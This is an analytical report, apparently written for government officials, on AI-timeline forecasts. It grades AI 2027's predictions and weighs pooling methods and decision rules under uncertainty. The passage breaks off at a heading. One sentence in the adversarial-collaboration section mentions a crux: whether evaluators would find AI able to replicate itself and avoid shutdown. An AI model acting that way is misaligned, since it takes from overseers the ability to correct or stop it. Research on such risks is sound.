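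Other mathematical forecasts have clearer outcomes. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks which capabilities AI had acquired from those its author had thought it might acquire during the year. One was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which several systems did in July when they achieved perfect scores. AI had clearly not acquired another of the listed capabilities by the time of the check.

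### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* is the easiest place to look for forecasts that were too fast, because it contains many dated predictions that its authors later graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If the scenario allowed 12 months for a change that took 16, the pace was 12 ÷ 16, or 75% of the scenario's. The paper estimates an overall pace of about 65% for 2025.

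This figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. I think that was sensible, and it also made their own scenario look worse.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to 70-90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They call this a rough range that depends on the choice of measures. They also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the rise does not come entirely from faster progress.

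The scenario greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, which is the question that matters most for SAR. Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, observed that by the AI Futures Project's own estimate this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the overall 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The AI Futures Project replied that a METR study published after the scenario had led it to lower its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Because that starting point had been too high, the 17% figure understates how much progress happened during 2025. The project also admitted that it has no good measure of the speed-up.

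*AI 2027* also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors at the end of 2025, but the authors later put the actual lead at zero to two months. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026 and a survey measure of public attention rising. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, neither had happened, and the authors call public attention their biggest predictive error. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

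In *Checking in on AI-2027*, someone outside the project found that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions were about a month late, but warned that these were the easiest to verify. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors suggested treating it as the 80th percentile for speed. If that was right, the authors thought there was an 80% chance that events would move more slowly than the scenario, so 65-90% of the scenario's pace is roughly what they should have expected.

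The leaders of AI companies have also tended to give dates that were too early. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18. By the same rule, something predicted in November 2026 for the end of 2027 would happen between the end of 2027 and early 2030. But Todd chose this rule after seeing the outcomes, and nobody knows whether it works for predictions over longer periods. These leaders also seldom state probabilities, so we can check whether an event happened on time but not whether they were calibrated. We will soon be able to check another case, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research tried to make more precise.

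### Direction and calibration

A forecaster who usually underestimates the pace of AI progress can still give well-calibrated intervals. Suppose she gives a median and an 80% interval for each of ten benchmarks. All ten scores turn out higher than her medians, but eight fall inside her intervals, which is the share she predicted. Another forecaster might have five outcomes above his intervals and five below. His errors have no consistent direction, but he was far too confident.

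If the ten benchmarks were independent, all ten scores would exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's medians only about once in 1,000 times, but if they all depend on how fast AI progressed that year, this could happen almost half the time. Errors in the same direction over several years are therefore better evidence of bias than errors on many benchmarks in one year. Superforecasters underestimated progress in both Steinhardt's project and the 2022 tournament, which may reflect a real bias, although the two sets of forecasts overlapped in time and covered some of the same tests.

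Todd's own record shows how hard it is to judge calibration from a few questions. Of five outcomes, three fell within his intervals and two were faster than his intervals allowed. If we assume he meant the intervals to contain 80% of outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time.

A consistent bias towards slow forecasts is a reason to move dates earlier, while overconfidence is a reason to widen the intervals. An official can't apply either correction to every forecaster. It makes no sense to raise the AI Futures range for TED-AI because superforecasters underestimated MATH scores in 2022. AI Futures has its own record, and until recently its scenario was too fast.

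### From benchmarks to TED-AI

No forecaster has a track record on questions closely comparable to TED-AI, because no such question has been settled. The available record mostly covers tests with clear answers, and forecasters disagree about what success on those tests implies. Epoch AI points out that this is a central difference between Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Erdil, who expects it much later. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected this to happen later.

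The benchmark record cannot settle their dispute. Suppose two forecasters both see a 90% chance that AI will beat top experts on every standard test before 2028, but one thinks such an AI would have a 60% chance of being a TED-AI and the other thinks 10%. If no TED-AI could arrive without passing the tests, their probabilities for TED-AI are 54% and 9%. Excellent benchmark forecasts would support the 90% they agree on, but would give little evidence for choosing between the 60% and the 10%.

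There are reasons to think the second step is difficult. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people in the industry had hoped that AI trained on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, would also improve at messier work, but during 2025 it became clear that this was happening much less than they had hoped. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks give quick feedback and seldom involve several jobs at once. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI can automate research in a company with millions of lines of code.

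Forecasts about the wider economy bear more directly on TED-AI, and here the forecasters who expected slower progress have done well. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. Yet AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, so customers were finding AI more useful. Both facts are compatible with TED-AI arriving before 2028 and with it taking another decade.

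The 2022 tournament gives another reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views of long-term risks. The long-term questions were mostly about catastrophe by 2100, so the result doesn't rule out a link between skill at forecasting benchmarks and skill at forecasting TED-AI. But no evidence has yet established that link, so an official who assumes it is relying on her own judgement.

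### How the AI Futures authors changed their minds

Another way to check forecasters is to look at how they revise their forecasts. The AI Futures forecasters publish their revisions with reasons, which makes the changes unusually easy to follow.

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028, after moving from 2027 while the authors wrote *AI 2027* |
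| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3-5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Median for an Automated Coder: Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Median for an Automated Coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All six authors think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027; Kokotajlo had previously given 50% for its arrival before 2029 |

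The December change attracted the most attention. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described it as a delay of about three years and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". His own forecast was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, so it moved by less than the headlines implied.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the December change to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The November revision rests mainly on METR's estimate of that same speed-up. The forecasters now think the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although early in the year they had put it far behind. Within a year, they have changed their view of it substantially in both directions.

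Other forecasters also pushed their timelines back in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, because its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible and had not seen it. This was reasonable, since not seeing fast progress had to lower his probability if seeing it would have raised it.

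In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier for several reasons, including METR's revised time horizons, results from new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research soon. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected full coding automation by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

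The forecasts moved partly because the question changed. The table covers an intelligence explosion, full coding automation and SAR, which need not arrive together. In August, the authors also decided that all their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already assumed this, but the supplementary materials implied the opposite. An author who had been allowing for government intervention would then have had to move her dates earlier, even if she had learned nothing new about AI.

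### Testing for too much movement

Large changes of mind can look like a sign of poor judgement, but a forecaster who never moved would be ignoring evidence. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test in 2021 for whether beliefs move too much or too little. It compares two quantities:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is the probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0 and 100%.

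For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the fact that her present probability, p, must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the next piece of evidence. If she expected to hold a higher one on average, she should raise her probability now. Call the next probability q, and write E for the average over what she might learn. Then:

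E[(q−p)²] = E[q²] − 2pE[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is:

p(1−p) − E[q(1−q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

Both calculations use E[q] = p and give the same result. For example, the forecaster in the previous section who said 47% saw a 40% chance of moving to 65% and a 60% chance of moving to 35%. His expected movement is 0.4 × 0.18² + 0.6 × 0.12², or 0.0216. His uncertainty is now 0.2491 and will be 0.2275 after either change, so it will also fall by 0.0216.

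Now suppose, purely for illustration, that someone's probability for TED-AI before 2028 went from 20% to 10% and then to 50%.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 0.01 | 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 |
| Total | 0.17 | −0.09 |

This forecaster has changed her mind a great deal and ended up less certain than when she started, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.26. For a Bayesian, the difference would average zero. Her positive difference could mean that she overreacts to news.

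But the rule holds only on average, and a perfect Bayesian can follow exactly this path. At 20%, she might expect the first piece of evidence to move her forecast to 10% or 30%, with equal chances. At 10%, she might then see a one in five chance of a report that would raise her forecast to 50%, and a four in five chance of one that would rule TED-AI out. Each probability is the weighted average of the ones that could follow it. Her chance of taking this path is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and on her other paths she would usually move less than her uncertainty fell.

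To show that a forecaster overreacts, we would need her probabilities on many questions that do not share a cause. If her movement exceeded her fall in uncertainty by an average of around 0.26 over 100 such questions, luck would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Asking 100 forecasters about TED-AI would not work as well, because they would all be responding to the same METR report.

The test also needs probabilities of the same event under the same conditions, which the authors' published medians for different milestones do not provide. Their dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that they respond too slowly to new information, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. An official could begin a proper record now by noting, at every update, each author's probability of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no slowdown.

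### The "under 4%" surprise

Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for reporting that even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the 1.7 they now estimate. Events that a well-calibrated model rates below 4% should happen at most about once in 25 times, so a single case does not prove that the model was badly calibrated. But the forecast was on the model's central subject and was less than three months old.

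The larger difficulty is that nobody has observed the speed-up directly. The authors calculated the factor of 1.7 from METR's estimate, which has a wide interval. Judges' marking settles who wins a gold medal at the Olympiad, but the speed-up figure depends on an estimate of how fast a company would have progressed without AI, and a better method could later produce a different answer.

How far the report should move someone who had accepted the model's forecast depends on how often such a report would be wrong. Assume she gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and that METR would report one that large 90% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report it 20% of the time when the true speed-up was smaller, her new probability is:

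(0.04 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 16%

If such false alarms happened only 2% of the time, it would be 65%, and she should still leave a 35% chance that the model's smaller speed-up was correct. The authors adjust the model's results for errors and omissions, so their starting probabilities may have been higher than the model's, and the estimate could reasonably move them further.

Their February 2027 median for SAR does not account for any of this doubt, because it uses only the model runs that matched the estimate, a small and unusual share of the model's runs. If the estimate is too high, they kept the wrong runs. If it is correct, the model had missed something important, and the remaining runs may be wrong about what happens next. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the SAR dates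 moved later, because the runs that matched only the November figure typically had faster growth.

If later work puts the November speed-up at 1.3, the model's forecast will look reasonable and the authors will have moved their dates too far. If it confirms 1.7, the model will have been wrong about the speed-up, which drives its forecasts, and critics who trusted its August dates will have been too slow to revise them.

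## Combining forecasts that disagree

The forecasters' records don't show whose forecast about TED-AI to believe, but an official with several forecasts can combine them, which is usually more accurate than choosing one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so taking the median helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have.

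A pooled forecast is one probability computed from several people's forecasts. The formula used to compute it hardly matters when the forecasters nearly agree, but it can change the policy when they disagree as much as they do about TED-AI.

### Four ways to pool the same forecasts

Suppose five forecasters put the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 at 2%, 5%, 35%, 50% and 65%. They all mean the same event and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

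The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number, here 157 ÷ 5, or 31.4%. It is the right answer for an official who thinks that one of the five forecasters understands AI correctly but has no idea which. She gives each a one in five chance of being that person, so she weights each forecast by one fifth, which produces the mean. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes Winkler and Poses, who concluded in 1993 that simple averages seem to work as well as more complex methods, or better.

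The median is the middle forecast, 35%. It suits a panel in which some people may have misread the question or answered carelessly, because one wild answer can't move it far. But it also ignores changes in the other forecasts unless they cross the middle one. If both sceptics raised their forecasts to 30%, the mean would rise to 42% and the median would stay at 35%. The median would fall to 20%, however, if the middle forecaster alone lowered her forecast to 20%.

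The third method works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The official averages the five log-odds and converts the result back to a probability:

average log-odds = (1/n) × the sum of ln(p/(1−p))

The five odds are 1/49, 1/19, 7/13, 1 and 13/7. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the fifth root. The product is 1/931 and its fifth root is 0.255, which corresponds to a probability of 20.3%.

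Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain that this would be justified only if every forecaster perceived a correct log-odds with random errors that average zero. They find that hard to believe, because it would mean that forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes.

Averaging log-odds does have the practical advantage that updating before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose everyone agrees that a new report is twice as probable if TED-AI is near as if it is not. The official gets 34% whether she updates the pooled forecast or asks all five forecasters to update and pools again. With the mean, she would get 48% the first way and 42% the second.

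Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, the 20.3% becomes 11.4%. Satopää and colleagues report that plain averages often do poorly in practice, and they cite work in which extremizing improved pooled forecasts of international events. This conflicts with the 1993 conclusion, and much of the difference is probably due to how much evidence the forecasters in each study shared.

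| Method | Pooled forecast | If the lowest forecast were 0.1% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31% | 31% |
| Median | 35% | 35% |
| Average log-odds | 20% | 12% |
| Average log-odds, extremized by 1.5 | 11% | 5% |

The last column shows how much influence the log-odds methods give to anyone who is nearly certain. If a sceptic rounded 0.3% down to 0%, both methods would give a combined forecast of 0%, whatever the other four forecasters said.

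Suppose the official is considering a measure that costs £25 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if TED-AI arrives, so her action threshold is 25%. The mean and the median are above the threshold, but the other two methods give results below it. If she picks the formula after seeing these results, she is in effect picking the policy. For a £5 million measure with the same benefit, the threshold is 5% and all four results exceed it. She should therefore check whether the choice of formula changes the decision before arguing about it.

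### Why an average is too cautious

The case for extremizing starts from a proof in Ranjan and Gneiting's *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, with probabilities that stay too close to the middle.

An example from Satopää and colleagues shows how this can happen. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip of it and estimate the chance that it has two heads. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3 and one who sees tails should say zero, and both are perfectly calibrated.

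If they see different flips, the average of their forecasts goes wrong in two of the three possible cases:

| What the two saw | Average forecast | True chance of two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and heads | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 33% | 0% |
| Tails and tails | 0% | 0% |

Each forecaster who saw heads allowed for the possibility that the coin was fair and landed heads by luck. A fair coin is less likely to land heads twice than once, but averaging the two forecasts leaves the probability of a fair coin where each forecaster put it.

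The general proof takes a few lines. Let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The covariance of two quantities measures how strongly they move together. A calibrated forecast's covariance with Y equals its own variance, so for the average of p and q:

covariance with Y = (Var(p) + Var(q))/2

variance of the average = (Var(p) + Var(q))/2 − Var(p−q)/4

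If the average were calibrated, the covariance and the variance would be equal. They differ by Var(p−q)/4, which is zero only if the two forecasters always give the same probability. In the coin example the covariance is 1/12 and the variance is 1/18, so when the average rises by one percentage point, the chance of the event rises by 1.5 points on average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) generalises this to many kinds of forecast and shows that the underconfidence is proportional to the expected disagreement.

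Real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, which weakens the argument for extremizing. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) points out that averaging tends to spread a forecast out, which helps explain why it works so well when forecasters' distributions are too narrow. If AI forecasters are overconfident, averaging partly corrects their overconfidence, and extremizing would reintroduce it.

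### When the forecasters share their evidence

Suppose the two forecasters had watched the same flip. Both still say 2/3, but now 2/3 is also the right pooled forecast, and extremizing it to 80% would be a mistake. An official who hears only the two forecasts can't tell whether to extremize them unless she also knows what each forecaster saw.

With two separate flips, the correct factor for extremizing the log-odds is 2, the number of independent observations. If the five TED-AI forecasters had entirely separate evidence and had all started from 50%, the factor would be 5 and the pooled forecast would be 1 in 932. That forecast isn't credible, because the five have mostly read the same papers and watched the same models. The more their evidence overlaps, the closer the factor should be to 1. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that with enough shared information, the best pooled forecast can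 be less extreme than the plain average.

They also object to measuring extremeness from 50%. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from that base rate. Suppose the five TED-AI forecasters all began at 5%, before looking at any recent evidence. Their log-odds average of 20% is then a move upwards, and extremizing it by the same factor of 1.5 gives 36% instead of 11%. An official who extremizes therefore has to state the forecasters' starting probability, and the forecasters may disagree about that too when the technology has no precedent.

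Analysts can estimate the right adjustment from past forecasts, as Lichtendahl and colleagues did for loan defaults and defective used cars. Their method was more accurate than the leading alternatives, but they had large sets of algorithms' forecasts with known outcomes. No comparable record exists for AI milestones, so a factor of 1.5 for TED-AI would be a guess.

The same problem affects how much weight to give a group. If n forecasters make equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

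effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If the correlation among the six AI Futures authors is 0.8, their effective number is 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2. With the same correlation, a hundred authors would count as about 1.25. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is likely to be high because the six work together and Lifland and colleagues built their update around one METR estimate.

Forecasters outside the group also relied on the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their forecast dates in response to it, and complains that they should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. An official who treats each of these revisions as independent evidence for short timelines is counting the same report several times.

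One forecaster with different evidence adds more information than several extra colleagues. Suppose the six authors average 50% and an outsider, whose errors are as large but unrelated to theirs, says 5%. Weighting all seven people equally gives a pooled forecast of 44% and an effective number of about 1.6 independent forecasters. Counting the six as little more than one person, with 55% of the total weight, gives a forecast of 30% and raises the effective number to 2.2.

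Close agreement can therefore mean very little. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had an AI model forecast economic figures while posing as many different experts, and the model in effect gave one opinion many times. The spread of its forecasts was roughly a hundredth of the spread among human forecasters, although the two panels were often about equally accurate.

Agreement may also just be a sign that a question is easy. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a council of AI advisers forecast price movements. Its average error was 10 percentage points when the advisers agreed most and 21 points when they agreed least, but a rule that always predicted no change had almost identical errors. The advisers agreed when prices were about to stay fairly still, and they showed no extra skill when they agreed.

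Old information can also produce a false consensus. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which forecasters whose evidence has gone stale all drift back towards the same long-run average. Their disagreement shrinks over time, even though each forecaster has growing reason to be unsure.

### Weighting by past performance

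An official can give more weight to people who have forecast well. The pooled forecast is then the sum of each person's probability multiplied by their weight, with the weights adding up to 1. This makes sense if skill on the questions used to set the weights carries over to the question at hand.

The best-known version comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. They give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of two scores, one for calibration and one for informativeness, which is higher when the expert's distributions are narrower. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

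The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would look at least this bad by chance. Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, one outcome falls below her 5th percentile, one above her 95th, and the other eight in between, four on each side of her median. Her score is 0.83. For the second, two outcomes fall below his 5th percentile, two above his 95th, and the other six in between, three on each side of his median. His score is 0.10. If their distributions are equally informative, his two extra misses cut his weight to about an eighth of hers.

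In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. On a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies. They did so because they produced narrower distributions, although their calibration was somewhat worse.

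For TED-AI, the result would depend on who writes the test. The record suggests that people who expected fast progress would do better on questions about benchmarks, and people who expected slow progress would do better on questions about GDP and employment. If all the forecasters are equally informative, the two scores above show how much this could matter. If the 35%, 50% and 65% forecasters each score 0.83 and the two sceptics each score 0.10, the weighted forecast is 46.5%. If the scores are swapped, it is about 11%. Both tests would be fair, and nobody knows which resembles TED-AI more closely, so equal weights are easier to defend for now.

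### What discussion can change

Combining the forecasters' evidence would be better than combining their numbers. Gneiting and Ranjan call this the theoretically optimal strategy, but they quote a warning by Dawid and colleagues that it can almost never be done, because companies keep data confidential and experts can't say exactly where their intuitions come from. Both obstacles are familiar in AI, but discussion can still bring out some of the evidence. If the two people who watched the coin talk to each other, they find out at once whether they saw the same flip, and if they did not, both move to 80%.

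How much there is to gain depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Murphy and colleagues measured this for the LEAP panel, on questions where experts gave percentiles as well as a median. The total variance of the pooled distribution has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' forecasts

Across all these questions, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variation in forecasts of the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030, and 59% in forecasts of the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs that year.

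These figures are for quantities, but the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question splits in a similar way. In the assumed set of five forecasts, the average is 0.314, so the pooled uncertainty, p(1−p), is 0.314 × 0.686, or 0.215. The forecasters' own uncertainties average 0.154, and the variance between their forecasts is 0.061. Disagreement therefore accounts for only 28% of the total, even though the forecasts range from 2% to 65%.

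If the five forecasters talked until they all said 31.4%, without learning anything new, their disagreement would vanish but the pooled uncertainty would still be 0.215. Talking helps when it uncovers a mistake or evidence that the others lacked. The 2% forecaster may have thought that TED-AI required firms to have replaced their staff, or the 65% forecaster may have missed a flaw in a benchmark. But if none of them knows whether an AI that passes every test can also do the messier parts of a job, they can only find out by observing such an AI at work.

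The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most relevant experiment. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

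The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

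The two sides also did not expect the next few years to resolve much of their disagreement. One of the best cruxes would close the gap by only about 5% on average. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes for either side.

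The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary forecasters might converge more. The dispute was mostly about what advanced AI would do. The two groups gave median probabilities of 90% and 88% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. A disagreement about whether TED-AI will arrive before 2028 should be easier to narrow, because the relevant evidence will come within months.

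Scientists in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more mixed results. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. An official could use that kind of finding even if neither side changed its probability.

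### What to tell the decision-maker

A minister who is given a pooled forecast also needs the individual forecasts, the pooling method and the reason for choosing it. In the AI-risk study, the mean of the two groups' final medians is about 10%, and their log-odds average is 1.7%. Neither figure is close to what the typical member of either group believed.

For TED-AI, the mean is a reasonable default. The forecasters disagree mainly about how AI works and what benchmarks show, and an official who can't tell who is right has no good reason to favour one of them. It also needs no guess about shared evidence or starting points, though she should still avoid letting one team's colleagues outvote everyone else. She might write to the minister:

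Five forecasters gave TED-AI a 2%, 5%, 35%, 50% and 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. The mean is 31%. We decided to use the mean before we saw the forecasts, because we could not tell whose view of AI was right. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 20%, which is below the threshold for the measure you are considering. The three highest forecasts rely on the same METR report. Two researchers at AI companies declined to answer, and we did not ask any labour economists.

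The details in the note are assumed, but its last sentence matters as much as the choice of formula. If the 2% forecaster had been too busy to reply, the mean would have been 39% and the log-odds average 32%. Both are above the 25% threshold, so the minister would have seen no sign that the method mattered.

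## Choosing an action when the probability is a range

A minister who receives one pooled figure, such as 31%, can check whether it is high enough to justify a measure. If she receives a range, some values in it may be high enough and others too low. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. These rules can lead to opposite choices, mostly because some require more caution than others.

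### The action threshold

Suppose TED-AI would cause a loss L if it arrived before 2028 and the government had done nothing. A measure costs C and removes a fraction e of that loss. If p is the chance that TED-AI arrives, then:

expected loss without the measure = pL

expected loss with the measure = C + p(1−e)L

The measure lowers the expected loss if peL is greater than C, so the government should take it when:

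p > C ÷ (eL)

Here p is the chance that TED-AI arrives if the government does nothing. The fraction e covers everything the measure achieves, whether it makes TED-AI less likely or less harmful.

If the measure costs £10 billion and would prevent half of a £100 billion loss, the action threshold is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20%. Every probability from 35% to 65% is above 20%, so the official should act, and she doesn't need to know what the range means or why it is so wide. With the same loss and effectiveness, the width matters only for measures that cost between £17.5 billion and £32.5 billion, because a cheaper measure is worth taking at every probability in the range and a more expensive one isn't worth taking at any of them.

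The other numbers in the formula are uncertain too. If experts agree only that the £10 billion measure would prevent between a quarter and three quarters of the loss, its threshold could be from 13% to 40%, and 40% is inside the forecast range. The official might then learn more by studying how well the measure works than by asking for a narrower forecast.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has spent much of his career studying policies whose effects the data can only bound, partly because nobody observes what the rejected policies would have done. Accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge award, Manski (2026) criticised economists for recommending "optimal" policies as if they knew enough to identify them. He calls this "incredible certitude" and thinks it harms society by leading governments to maximise a hypothetical welfare instead of the real one, and to undervalue both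 research and strategies for coping with uncertainty. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) describes a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. An official who insists on exactly 50% for TED-AI and exactly 0.5 for e will get a clear answer only because she assumed those exact values.

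### When the threshold falls inside the range

Now suppose the measure costs £30 billion, and everything else stays the same. The threshold rises to 60%, which is inside the range.

| Chance of TED-AI | Expected loss with the measure | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | £47.5 billion | £35 billion |
| 50% | £55 billion | £50 billion |
| 65% | £62.5 billion | £65 billion |

The official's choice now depends on her rule.

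| Rule | With the measure | Without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint: lowest expected loss at 50% | 55 | 50 | Do nothing |
| Gamma-maximin: lowest worst-case expected loss | 62.5 | 65 | Take the measure |
| Minimax regret: smallest possible regret | 12.5 | 2.5 | Do nothing |
| Hurwicz, with 70% of the weight on the worst case | 58 | 56 | Do nothing |
| E-admissibility: anything that is best at some probability in the range | best above 60% | best below 60% | Either |
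| Maximality: anything that no single alternative beats throughout the range | not beaten | not beaten | Either |

Using the midpoint suits a Bayesian who thinks the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it, and it adds no caution for a wide range. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, questions this with two urns of black and white balls. One urn has been sampled a million times, and half the draws were black. The other has never been sampled. A Bayesian who gives black a 50% chance in both must be indifferent between betting on either urn, but many people prefer the sampled one, and Hill finds that reasonable.

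Midpoints can also be inconsistent when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose an official gives a 20-60% chance to each of three possibilities: TED-AI arrives before 2029, it arrives between 2029 and 2035, or it arrives later or never. The midpoints are 40% each, which adds up to 120%. If she bought a ticket on each possibility for £40, worth £100 if that possibility came true, she would spend £120 and get £100 back whatever happened.

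### Planning for the worst

An official who follows the Gamma-maximin rule judges each option at the probability in the range that is worst for it, then picks the option that does best. In the example, both options get worse as TED-AI becomes more likely, so she compares them at 65%, the top of the range, and ignores the rest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its best-known defence.

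Gamma-maximin can lead a decision-maker to choose an option that is not best at any probability she considers possible. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The options include a gamble that pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, one that pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a certain payoff of 2.35. Gamma-maximin selects the certain 2.35, because the 3-or-2 gamble's expected payoff could be as low as 2.28. Yet at every chance of heads in the range, at least one of the three gambles has an expected payoff above 2.35.

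An older version of the rule ignores probabilities and considers only the worst outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to it in 1951, in a passage reproduced in lecture slides from cemmap, a centre for econometrics research. He called it "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that in some cases its users would behave as if they knew nothing, however many relevant experiments were done. Gamma-maximin is milder, because evidence that lowers the top of the range can change the choice.

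Under the Hurwicz rule, the official sets her own degree of pessimism by choosing how much weight to give each option's worst and best expected losses, then picks the option with the lowest weighted average. With all the weight on the worst case, the rule is the same as Gamma-maximin. With equal weights, it gives the same answer here as using the midpoint of the probability range. She would take the £30 billion measure only if she put more than 83% of the weight on the worst case. The rule makes her attitude explicit but doesn't determine what the weight should be, so a minister could easily choose the weight that gives the answer she wanted.

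### Keeping regret small

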